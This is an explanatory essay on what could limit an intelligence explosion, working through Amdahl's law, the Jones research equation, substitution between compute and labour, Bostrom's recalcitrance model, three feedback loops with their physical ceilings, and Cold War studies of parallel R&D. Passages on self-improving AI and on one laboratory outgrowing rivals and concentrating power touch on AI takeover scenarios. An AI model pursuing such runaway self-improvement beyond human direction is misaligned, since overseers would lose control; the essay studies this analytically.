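# Which bottlenecks would limit an intelligence explosion, and how to tell

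## What an intelligence explosion is and what makes a bottleneck bind

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence that occurs because AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes its scale roughly as AI-driven progress compressing years of advances into months or less. The gains may come from better hardware, better software or both. In a software intelligence explosion, they all come from better AI software while the stock of computing power ("compute") stays the same. Much of the recent analysis concerns this software route, since a developer can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

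### Good's argument and the question it leaves open

The idea of an intelligence explosion is usually credited to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which most writers date to 1965, opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defines this as a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Yudkowsky reprinted this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes explicit that the process repeats, with one AI system building a second, which builds a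 third, and so on.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. It follows only if each round of improvement yields enough to make the next one possible, and it is fast only if the rounds are short. Yudkowsky, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called the first condition the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in December 1942. On average, each neutron in the reactor led to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late, from the further breakdown of short-lived fission products. Without these delayed neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died away, so the neutron level could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons allowed. If the prompt neutrons, which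 are released immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The same arithmetic applies to any feedback loop, so the point does not depend on an analogy between uranium and minds, which Yudkowsky did not intend. Whether a loop grows depends on the return per round, and its slowest essential step limits how fast it can grow. Good does not specify which step that is in AI research. Chan and colleagues name four candidates. Returns may diminish as researchers use up the easy ideas and duplicate one another's work. Experiments need compute, and training needs data. Some tasks may resist automation. And some processes, especially long training runs, take time no matter how many researchers are available.

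### Serial stages, parallel stages and the critical path

Two cooks are making soup and bread. The bread takes 20 minutes of kneading, 90 of rising and 40 in the oven, 150 in all. The soup takes 120 minutes of chopping for one cook and then 60 of simmering, 180 in all.

Chopping is a parallel stage because several people can split the work and do it at the same time. Rising is a serial stage. It can't start until the kneading is finished, and adding cooks doesn't remove the wait. The critical path is the longest chain of dependent steps, and its length is the shortest time in which the dinner can be ready. In this example, the critical path runs through the soup and takes 180 minutes.

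A constraint on an input or stage is binding if loosening it would speed up the whole process, while loosening the others would do little. At the start of the evening, the binding constraint is the number of hands. One helper who halves the chopping time brings the soup down to 120 minutes, but dinner still takes 150 because the critical path now runs through the bread, so ten more helpers would save no more time. Warming the kitchen so that the dough rises in an hour would have saved no time before the helper arrived, but now it saves 30 minutes. Which constraint binds therefore depends on how much the cooks already have of the other inputs.

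The economist Jakub Growiec found the same pattern at the scale of a whole economy in *Automation, Partial and Full* (2021). In that paper, automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the remaining steps, and the scarcity of that work then holds back growth. The bottleneck disappears once machines can do the entire task. Partial and full automation can therefore have quite different effects, even when the last step left to automate looks minor.

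Some stages of research, like the rising of dough, can't be sped up by adding workers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of engineers trying to raise a robot factory's productivity. They have to identify possible improvements, put them in place and test them, probably over several rounds. With today's tools, no number of today's engineers could double the factory's output in ten minutes. An accurate simulator of the production line would help by letting them test many changes at the same time. A tool can therefore turn a serial stage into a parallel one, so which stages are serial depends on the technology available.

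### Amdahl's law

The simplest formula for a serial stage comes from computing, where Gene Amdahl published it in 1967:

speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Here s is the fraction of the original time spent on serial work, and N is the factor by which the rest speeds up, for instance because N workers split it. A job that took one unit of time now takes s for the serial part plus (1 − s)/N for the rest, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new.

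Suppose that a tenth of a project is serial. Ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred workers 9.2 times and a thousand 9.9 times. The speedup can't exceed 10 times, which is 1/s, however many workers are added. With a hundred workers, the serial tenth already takes up 92% of the remaining time, so almost any further gain has to come from shortening it, which more workers can't do. Trammell notes that training runs and experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more compute allows more experiments at once, but shortening any single experiment takes an advance such as faster-running chips.

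*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to people working with AI, treating the part of a task that is new, and so still needs human thought, as the serial share. The paper also cites a well-known counterpoint, Gustafson's law of 1988. Amdahl's formula assumes a job of fixed size, but Gustafson observed that people who get more machines often take on a larger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. An AI laboratory with a thousand times as many researchers might still spend three months on a training run but put far more improvements into it. A cap on how fast one project can go therefore does not translate directly into a cap on progress.

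### The research equation

Research also differs from a dinner in that nobody knows how much of it there is to do, and each discovery changes the cost of the next. Economists therefore model the rate of progress. Most work on intelligence explosions uses an equation that goes back to Charles Jones in 1995, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes as

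dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The symbols mean the following.

- A is the level of AI technology, or software quality where compute stays constant, and dA/dt is the amount by which it rises per unit of time.
- R is research effort: human and AI labour together with the compute that it uses. (Tadepalli's own model leaves out the compute for running experiments.)
- δ is a constant that converts effort into progress.
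- λ, the parallel-work exponent, gives the effect of more effort at one moment. Doubling R multiplies the pace by 2^λ, which is 2 if λ is 1 and about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. Economists call the loss "stepping on toes": researchers duplicate and crowd one another.
- β, the idea-difficulty exponent, measures how quickly progress gets harder. If A doubles while R stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by a factor of 2^β. Ord calls this "fishing out".

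If research effort is constant and β is above zero, the growth rate of technology falls towards zero. In this model, steady exponential progress requires effort to grow steadily too, with λ times the growth rate of effort (R) equal to β times the growth rate of technology (A). Technology then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. This ratio is r, the return to research effort, which is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

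Full automation closes the loop. If compute stays constant and software becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the equation makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). Take λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, values chosen only for illustration, so that r is 1.5. Each doubling of A then raises the growth rate by about 15%, and the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last. With β = 0.8 instead, r is 0.75 and every doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. At r = 1 progress continues at an even pace. The published central estimates that Tadepalli collects run from about 0.8 to 4, which puts the threshold inside the range. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β. It also has its threshold at 1, but its values are not comparable: in the first example it would be 1.2.)

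One of the two important simplifications in this model is that it treats better software as proportionally more researchers. This is natural for efficiency gains, which allow more copies of the same system, but Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable for gains in ability. Tadepalli objects that if effort is a single quantity, then some number of first-year computer science students must do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models.

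The other is that λ stays the same however large R becomes, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell rejects this. He argues that effective research effort at any moment is the smaller of two amounts, the supply of researchers and other inputs and the amount that current tools can divide, coordinate and recombine. He calls these tools parallelization technology. He thinks the supply of inputs has usually been the tighter limit, which would explain why older models left out parallelization technology and why past data are little help in estimating the ceiling it sets.

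### Combining inputs that replace each other badly

R lumps together inputs that may or may not stand in for one another. A laboratory with a million AI researchers and no chips for experiments has plenty of labour, but perhaps not much research effort. The usual way to combine two inputs is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

Y = (a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, here research effort. C is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI, each measured relative to its starting level, so that C = L = 1 gives Y = 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how important compute is at the start. The exponent ρ, which is at most 1, sets how easily one input can replace the other. Instead of ρ, economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ).

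When ρ is above zero, adding labour alone can raise output without limit. When ρ is below zero, research needs both inputs, and if compute stays at its starting level of C = 1, output never exceeds a^(1/ρ), however much labour is added. Amdahl's law is the case ρ = −1, where the formula becomes Y = 1/(a + (1 − a)/L), with the weight of compute, a, replacing the serial share and labour, L, replacing N.

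The table works this out for a = 0.1 and unchanged compute.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 90 | none |
| 0 (as a limit) | 1 | 63 | none |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 28 | 100 |
| −1 (Amdahl's law) | 0.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
| −2 | 0.33 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| minus infinity | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ceiling is very sensitive to ρ. Tadepalli reports that calibrated growth models put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67. If the same range held for compute and labour, the ceiling could be anywhere from 10 to 100. Researchers still disagree about whether ρ is below zero for those two inputs.

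The formula also gives "binding" a numerical meaning. With ρ = −1, 1% more labour initially adds about 0.9% to research effort and 1% more compute adds 0.1%, so labour binds. After labour has grown a hundredfold, the figures are 0.08% and 0.92%, so compute binds, even though ρ and the weights are unchanged.

### Three questions that run together

An intelligence explosion raises three questions that are often merged: whether progress speeds up once, whether it keeps accelerating, and how far it goes before it stops. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a separate parameter for each: the initial speed-up from automation, the return r, and the distance to the limits of software.

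Suppose automation multiplies research effort by ten once, and effort then stays constant. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the growth rate of software quality jumps fourfold. It then declines as ideas get harder to find, and returns to its original level once software quality has risen about 32-fold. This is a one-off speed-up, very large by most people's standards, but not a self-sustaining loop. Its size depends on λ, on serial stages and on whichever input is scarce when automation arrives.

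For acceleration to continue, better software has to keep raising research effort. Chan and colleagues treat self-sustaining acceleration as necessary for a software intelligence explosion, meaning that progress speeds up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or compute. Under full automation, an r above 1 is enough for this. When AI does only part of the work, Tadepalli finds that the share of research tasks AI can perform and how much research it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks must both improve fast enough, with the slower of the two determining the outcome.

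If AI automates 90% of tasks and no more, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5, Tadepalli's formula caps research effort at 100 times what the human staff could do alone. Amdahl's law would give a cap of 10. The other factor of ten comes from moving all the human researchers to the remaining tenth of the tasks. Moving people to a training run would not speed it up in the same way. A hundredfold rise in effort might be hard to tell apart from an explosion at first, but the growth rate would fall once effort reached the cap. An explosion could also fail if AI learned ever more tasks but became no more efficient, because the same compute would have to spread over more tasks and the automated workforce would not grow.

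Fixed delays also affect continued acceleration. When r is above 1 under full automation, A reaches infinity at a definite date in the research equation, and in Tadepalli's model accelerating without end is equivalent to reaching infinity. Ord shows that a curve can outgrow every exponential without ever reaching a vertical asymptote. An asymptote requires the time for one trip around the loop, which he calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero. If every round takes three months and successive rounds multiply software quality by 2, 4, 8 and 16, quality rises 1,024-fold in a year even though the rounds never get shorter. A minimum training time therefore rules out the asymptote but still allows growth that most people would readily call explosive.

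How far an intelligence explosion would go is a separate question. Chan and colleagues point out that r must eventually fall below 1, because AI progress will meet computational and physical limits, and that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. Ord expects the explosive curve to be the early part of an S-curve. That part might be brief and still cover many orders of magnitude of capability. A distant limit would barely affect the first jump, but a near one could end the explosion early even if r started well above 1.

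### The order of work

To find the binding constraint, an analyst first lists the sources of gain, because a delay in training new models from scratch does not delay improvements to existing models. The analyst then sorts the stages behind each source into serial and parallel to find the critical path, and measures the delays along it in weeks, months or years. Next, the analyst estimates how much a further doubling of AI researchers, compute or automation would add, which gives the values of λ, β and ρ. The research equation and the CES formula combine these estimates into a growth rate and show which assumption the answer depends on.

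The check against real laboratories comes last because researchers' answers about what holds them up apply only to the present mix of people, chips and automation. In the kitchen, the cooks would have said they needed more hands, but only the first extra helper was useful.

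## Listing the preconditions and the sources of gain

For each source of gain, a useful list records what improves, what must be in place before the improvement can start, and what would exhaust the source. Researchers have drawn up several such lists since 2008, some sorted by the pattern a gain follows and others by the input that supplies it. Two lists can therefore describe the same event under different names, and an analyst who merges them without noticing the overlap will count it twice.

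### Patterns of gain

The oldest of these lists comes from a blog debate in November 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky gave five reasons to expect sudden jumps in the ability of a self-improving AI: cascades, cycles, insight, recursion and magic. The post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* covers the first three.

In a cascade, one improvement leads to another of a different kind. Yudkowsky guesses that our ancestors' skill at modelling other minds led to better models of themselves, then to language, politics and a greater advantage from outwitting rivals, all without natural selection working any faster. Farming likewise led to trade, which led to records of debt, which led to writing.

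A cycle is a very regular cascade in which a step's output becomes its own input. Fermi's reactor is again an example. Physicists built it in layers, and the 57th layer was much like the 56th, but adding it took the reactor over the threshold.

An insight is knowledge that makes many problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. Yudkowsky finds a rough biological counterpart in the ribosome, the cell's protein-making machinery, which could make a far wider range of proteins than it first made. One insight can lead to others, but the same insight can't be repeated for further gains, so nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful.

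In recursion, a system improves itself. Most of Yudkowsky's examples produce disappointing results. Suppose a compiler, which translates programmers' code into machine code, makes itself 20% faster and so has time to find more improvements on the next pass. Under his simplified assumptions, the total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and levels off at 25%. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, went further. It used rules of thumb, some of which could rewrite other rules and even themselves. It became champion of the war game Traveller without having played a human before, but its improvements led to too few new ones, and it stalled even with Lenat's help.

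Yudkowsky uses the word "magic" for gains that nobody can foresee. The Victorians might have predicted flying machines, but probably not nanotechnology, and a mind smarter than ours should surprise us even more. An analyst can allow for such gains but can't specify their preconditions or limits.

A good test for what belongs on the list is how much of an improvement goes into better tools that then help make still better ones. The test comes from an exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky about Douglas Engelbart, who pioneered the computer mouse. Hanson had asked why Engelbart, who planned for teams to build tools for building better tools, did not take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might give its user a 10% advantage on some problems, but that a mouse doesn't design better mice. Hanson thought 10% was far too low for a modern office worker. Yudkowsky replied that the reinvestable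 part of the improvement is what matters. By that test, an AI system that doubles a law firm's output adds little, while one that finds errors in training code adds a good deal.

The five patterns overlap. If an AI system discovers a better training method, that single gain counts as an insight, a step in a cascade and a case of recursion. The patterns also omit chips, electricity and money. It is also unclear whether any of them should produce a jump. *Discontinuous paths*, which began as a comment in an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), points out that technology nearly always advances fairly smoothly. Brain emulation, which means copying a working brain into software, might be an exception because it would start from a finished design. People who expect a jump from AI designed by humans need some other reason.

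### What a machine researcher starts with

In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) treat human-level AI as a precondition and see a substantial chance that someone will build it before 2100. If that happens, they think vastly superhuman AI has a good chance of following, partly because software has advantages over a brain from the start. It can use more hardware than fits in a skull, pass signals faster than nerves do, and work through longer chains of sequential steps. People can also copy and edit it. Copies with the same goal avoid many of the disputes that slow human teams, and designers might remove some of the biases in human reasoning.

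Most of these advantages are one-off differences between a machine and a person. They create a feedback loop only when the machine's work is used to build better AI, which is Yudkowsky's test. The list also covers only the researcher's abilities and leaves out running experiments and making chips.

### Effort and resistance

Bostrom compresses all this into a fraction, which *Superintelligence 6*, the reading group's page on his fourth chapter, gives as

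rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. At first, people supply the optimisation power, both the project's own staff and the rest of the world, whose tools and ideas the project uses. As the system becomes more capable, it contributes a growing share. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which the system becomes the main source of its own improvement.

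The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, quotes the figures from Bostrom's illustration: after the crossover, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 and reaches infinity at 18. A short calculation reproduces them. Let I be the system's intelligence, with I = 1 at the crossover. People go on supplying a constant effort c, which until then had doubled I every 18 months. The system supplies c·I, so at the crossover it matches them. Recalcitrance is 1/I, so each unit of intelligence takes less effort than the one before:

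dI/dt = (c + c·I) · I

Without the system's contribution, its intelligence, I, would keep doubling every 18 months. If the system contributes but recalcitrance stays at its starting value, the thousandfold gain takes about thirteen and a half years. The explosion therefore needs both the feedback and the falling recalcitrance. In the research equation with λ = 1, constant recalcitrance means β = 1. Bostrom's assumption means β = 0, in which case a fixed effort produces the same percentage growth forever.

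*What is optimization power, formally?*, a LessWrong post, argues that Bostrom's definition of optimisation power is empty because it relies on the rate of improvement and on recalcitrance, which is just as vague. If the only evidence about optimisation power and recalcitrance is how fast the system improves, a slow year could mean weak effort or strong resistance, and the equation rules nothing out. One reply was that the term works well informally, and better than "intelligence", as long as nobody takes it too literally. Another proposed measuring a process by its regret, the gap between the result it gets and the best possible result.

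The definition of electrical resistance as voltage divided by current has content, despite looking similarly circular, because voltage and current can be measured separately. Economists can likewise measure research effort on its own, by counting researchers or adding up what they cost, and then calculate recalcitrance from effort and progress. The calculation becomes circular if they weight researchers by quality and judge quality by the progress.

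The left-hand side of the equation is also poorly defined. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* names Bostrom's thin treatment of intelligence as the biggest problem with his argument. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to another critic, says Bostrom cares about intelligence for its potential to solve practical problems and shape the future. For an intelligence explosion, the practical problem is AI research, so an analyst can put research ability on the left-hand side without having to define intelligence in general.

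### Whether recalcitrance has been falling

Thorstad mainly objects that Bostrom gives too little evidence for low recalcitrance. Two of Bostrom's reasons, in Thorstad's view, merely restate the hope behind the hypothesis: that a single clever software insight might produce superintelligence, and that a system's general reasoning might at some point take over from its narrower skills and start improving the system. Both are possible, but Bostrom gives no evidence that either is likely. Thorstad finds three other suggestions plausible: engineers could quickly refine the first brain emulation, an AI could absorb the contents of something like the Library of Congress, and its owners could buy more hardware. These would bring real gains, but nothing shows that the gains would be large and long-lasting enough to support Bostrom's conclusion.

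The remaining argument is historical. Bostrom supposes that roughly constant effort doubled the capacity of systems every 18 months, about the pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) combined with better software. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of 18, and firms kept Moore's law going by using more labour and capital. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

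Whether recalcitrance has risen depends on the unit of progress. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over those 43 years, while effort rose eighteen-fold. The effort behind each *additional transistor* therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000, but the effort behind each *doubling* rose eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues for counting doublings because exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If every doubling of hardware adds the same amount of intelligence, recalcitrance rose. But a self-improvement loop depends on the research a system can do, which neither transistor counts nor chess ratings measure.

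The best reply to Thorstad comes from the same history. An eighteen-fold rise in effort is a little over four doublings, and it produced about 21 doublings of hardware. That is a return of roughly five doublings of hardware per doubling of effort, far above the threshold of one. Ideas did get harder to find, but too slowly to stop such a loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues more generally that feedback could outrun diminishing returns. The chip figure overstates the return to AI research labor, though, because the effort behind it included laboratories and machinery as well as thinking, and AI researchers would supply only the thinking. The returns to software research may also be lower than those to hardware research.

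Thorstad is right that Bostrom's examples don't establish an intelligence explosion. They can still go on the list as candidate sources of gain, since listing one means only that the gain is possible under a stated precondition.

### Three loops

Yudkowsky observed that discoveries have no common unit, which makes it hard to say how many it takes to produce the next. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, uses effective compute as the unit, meaning computing power adjusted for how well the software uses it. A program that gets the same result from half the computation doubles effective compute, just as a second set of chips would. The sources of gain in effective compute fall into three feedback loops, each with its own precondition.

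- **Software.** AI improves training algorithms, data and the ways of getting more out of a finished model. This loop needs AI that can do the work of all the researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory.
- **Chip technology.** AI designs better chips, which existing factories then make. It needs AI that can do the research of chip designers such as NVIDIA, manufacturers such as TSMC and toolmakers such as ASML.
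- **Chip production.** AI and robots build more chips. They would have to mine and transport the materials, put up the factories and run them.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect AI to automate these kinds of work in the order given. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI laboratories can observe their own work and generate the data to train on. Much of the knowledge behind chips is held in other companies and passes from master to apprentice, and testing an idea takes a physical experiment. Chip production also needs advanced robots. *The industrial explosion* likewise predicts that physical work will be automated after cognitive work. Its rough estimates are that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, and robots perhaps every one to four years. The waiting times also grow from one loop to the next, from months to years.

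The effects of the feedback loops add together, so a software loop too weak to accelerate on its own might accelerate if chips also improve. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 50% with software alone, 75% with software and chip technology, and 90% with all three loops. These estimates are judgements and leave out human obstacles such as regulation or conflict.

The paper calls its choice of three loops "somewhat arbitrary". An analyst who cares about delays might put NVIDIA's chip designs and ASML's machines in separate rows, because a new design can often go straight into production, while an improvement to the machines has to wait until somebody has built and installed them. Software could be split too, since fine-tuning an existing model takes far less time than training a new one, and the gains from it may also run out sooner. Buying more chips and hiring more staff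 also raises effective compute, but these are outside inputs and not part of any loop, so they don't count towards self-sustaining acceleration.

### How far each loop could run

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which Forethought published as a rough research note, estimates, in factors of ten, how much room for progress is left in each loop.

The estimate for software starts from the human brain. A person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Extrapolating from earlier models, the note assumed that training GPT-6, then still in the future, would take 10^29 FLOP. If each computation were equally useful, the model would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than a person. The note allows another four to ten orders for improving on the brain, because people spend little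 of their lives on concentrated study, they could learn from much better material, and biology restricts how a brain can work. This gives a total possible gain of 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

Chip technology is measured here in FLOP per joule. Today's chips perform about 10^13. Better versions of the same kind of chip might be 200 times as efficient, a gain of a little over two orders of magnitude. Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule. If one operation erases about ten bits, the ceiling is 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's chips. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle exceed that ceiling.

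The measure for chip production is energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity when the note appeared in March 2025. That share could perhaps grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could raise the total energy supply about 3,000-fold. Combined, these would give a 300,000-fold increase, or about five orders of magnitude. Capturing all the sun's output from space would add another nine.

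Adding the rounded figures gives 12 orders of magnitude for software alone, 18 with chip technology and 23 with Earth-based production. The software figure is the least certain because it depends on how much compute the first system at the level of top human experts needs. If 10^27 FLOP were enough, that system would be a hundred times as efficient as the note assumed, and the remaining room for software gains would shrink to 10 orders of magnitude. Forethought puts the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and between GPT-3 and GPT-4, at about three orders of magnitude, so software alone would have room for three or four such jumps if ability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in recent years.

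A feedback loop can stall long before it reaches its physical limits. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes one scenario in which a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude and is followed by slower growth that depends on chips and factories. Physical limits are unlikely to stop a software explosion early. More likely causes include new ideas becoming harder to find or a shortage of compute for experiments.

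### One project or a whole economy

When Bostrom's book came out, Hanson accepted that smarter machines could greatly speed up economic growth, but he could not see how one project with a tiny share of the world's resources could outgrow everyone else within weeks. He compares the idea to a medieval villager who hears that "industry" is coming and imagines one blacksmith forging it. In his view, intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks well and rests on thousands of good modules, so there is no single place to improve it. Better methods of innovation would also help other firms nearly as much as the project that found them. The project could keep its methods secret, but it would then lose the income from selling them and the improvements that others might add.

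In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the gain would come from insight, and that programmers who understood something basic about intelligence could suddenly take the lead over those who didn't. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research up to the early 1990s, had never seen a choice between reasonable designs make a huge difference.

Copying automated AI researchers gives a stronger reply, because it needs no great insight. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects automation to multiply the few hundred researchers and engineers at a leading laboratory more than 100,000-fold, to tens of millions. Hanson's argument rests on the premise that a laboratory has only a tiny share of the world's research effort, which would no longer be true of a laboratory with that workforce. However, the laboratory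 would need enough chips to run them all and a lead over rivals trying to do the same.

Hanson's picture also fits some loops better than others. The owners of the best algorithms and the most chips could run the software loop alone, and Forethought thinks this could concentrate power in one country or even one company. The chip technology loop needs suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The chip production loop also needs mining, construction and energy, so a breakthrough in one laboratory would have to wait for a large part of the economy. To reflect Hanson's point, the list should record which preconditions a laboratory can meet alone and which it has to buy from others.

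### Four ways for AI labour to grow

The loops describe what AI researchers would improve. The amount of AI research labour can also grow in four ways: more copies, faster copies, better judgement and better coordination. Bostrom similarly separates speed, collective and quality superintelligence. Marcus Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) also distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, since the same mind on a faster computer only reaches the same answers sooner.

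A hypothetical project shows why the difference matters. It has three rounds, each with ten days of thought and a twenty-day experiment, so it takes 90 days.

More copies of the researcher save no time if one mind has to do the thinking in sequence, though they could run other projects. Copies that think ten times as fast cut each round from 30 days to 21, and the project from 90 days to 63. A researcher with better judgement might pick the right experiment sooner and finish in two rounds, or 60 days, at the old speed. Better coordination could save time by letting several copies share the ten days of thought, and it would also keep them from repeating one another's experiments. Running more copies takes more compute, and running them faster takes faster chips or more efficient software. Judgement is harder to improve, because somebody has to find a way to train it, and it can take months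 to learn whether a research decision was good.

### Counting each gain once

The most common double count is to add gains that a system's starting level already includes. Bostrom suggests that a new human-level AI could improve quickly by reading the internet or by moving to much more hardware. Participants in *Superintelligence 6* asked why such an AI would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. Developers now train language models on a large part of the internet, long before the models can do research. They also use large amounts of hardware on a model before it reaches human level. Adding both gains to the abilities of such a system therefore counts them twice. One participant replied that a weaker system might be unable to use a resource at all below some threshold, so the gain would still be available. That could be true of a particular resource, but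 then the threshold needs an explanation, and the gain still comes only once.

Counting the same compute toward both more AI researchers and faster ones is another double count. Chips that can run 1,000 AI researchers at normal speed might instead run 100 at ten times that speed, but running all 1,000 at the faster speed would require better chips or software.

Software efficiency is easy to count twice, because doubling it also doubles the AI workforce. An analyst who treats these as separate gains and multiplies them will get a fourfold gain, when both are the same twofold gain. The extra AI researchers may well produce further gains, but those should be counted in the next round.

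Forethought avoids this double counting in its physical limits by multiplying FLOP per joule by joules to get total FLOP, so no improvement appears in both factors. If the note had also measured chip production in FLOP, every improvement in chip design would have been counted twice.

In the table below, the rows for AI labour are inputs to the rows for the loops, so the two groups should not be multiplied together. Finished models have their own row because they can improve without a new training run.

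| Source of gain | Precondition | What would exhaust it |
|---|---|---|
| Software: new models | AI able to do a laboratory's research; compute for experiments and training | Better algorithms run out, after perhaps 12 orders of magnitude |
| Software: finished models | A trained model to build on | Diminishing returns, until a new model is ready |
| Chip technology | AI able to do the research of the chip industry; factories that can adopt the results | About 2 orders of magnitude for the present kind of chip, about 6 at Landauer's limit |
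| Chip production | Robots for mining, construction and manufacturing | Energy: about 5 orders of magnitude on Earth, 9 more from the sun |
| Human staff and purchased chips | Money, and suppliers with capacity to spare | Budgets, skilled people and chip supply |
| Resources not yet used | A system that can use what earlier ones could not | A single use |
| More copies of AI researchers | A capable model and compute to run it | Compute, or work that can be divided |
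| Faster copies | Faster chips or leaner software | Waits for experiments and training runs |
| Better judgement | A way to train and test research decisions | Unknown |
| Better coordination | Tools for dividing and recombining research | The steps that have to happen in sequence |

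## Sorting the stages of development into serial and parallel

A source of gain adds nothing until someone turns it into a working system, which usually takes a project with several stages. More researchers or machines speed up the stages that can run in parallel, but the stages that must run in sequence limit how fast the project can finish. Economists were working on how to sort stages this way by the 1950s, for weapons rather than software.

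### Rival designs side by side

The US Air Force often had to commit to an aircraft or missile before anyone knew which design would work. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), a RAND Corporation study, models a remedy in which rival projects run side by side through the early, cheap stages before one is chosen. Nelson thought this suited cases where the advance sought was large, nobody could tell which design was best, and a prototype cost little compared with the whole system.

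Scherer's *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (2011, revised from a 2007 paper) retells an example that Nelson published. An air force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. It has a 40% chance of revealing a good design, which takes another $50 million and 20 months to develop. A poor design takes another $100 million and 50 months. With one prototype, the project takes 58 months and costs $90 million on average. With two built in parallel, the chance of at least one good design rises to 64%, and the averages fall to 50.8 months and $88 million. A third cuts the average time to 46.5 months but raises the average cost to $90.8 million, which is worthwhile if the air force would pay $1 million to save a month, as Nelson assumed.

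Extra prototypes improve the odds of finding a good design, but they don't shorten either stage. Even with unlimited prototypes the project would take 40 months, because full development can't begin until the tests are over.

### Why people work in sequence

Scherer objects that Nelson considered only prototypes built at the same time. The Air Force could also build one, continue if it is good, and otherwise scrap it and try another. With up to three attempts, this takes 65.7 months and costs $80.4 million on average, which is slower but cheaper than any of the parallel plans. Scherer finds that faster development generally costs more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted that the quickest approach was also the least expensive, which would have been true of Nelson's second prototype.

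Plans that mix serial and parallel attempts often do best. Scherer considers a case in which each attempt takes a year, costs $1,000 and has a 1% chance of success, and a success is worth $25,000 a year. For each schedule, he finds the most profitable number of attempts, assuming work stops once one succeeds.

| Attempts spread over | Attempts if none succeeds early | Chance of success | Expected development time |
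|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 108 | 66% | 1.00 years |
| 2 years | 174 | 83% | 1.42 years |
| 3 years | 222 | 89% | 1.70 years |
| 4 years | 264 | 93% | 1.92 years |

Going from one year to two raises profits substantially, but a third or fourth year adds little. Working in sequence makes more sense when researchers learn from failed attempts what to try next, while working in parallel makes more sense when teams can learn from one another as they go or when a second success is still useful. All of these conditions can hold in AI research. For example, two improvements to a training method can often go into the same model. A laboratory therefore can't decide how to schedule its experiments from the theory alone.

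The most profitable plans in Scherer's table run some attempts one after another, even though no attempt depends on any other. A laboratory that works in sequence may therefore be doing so only to save money.

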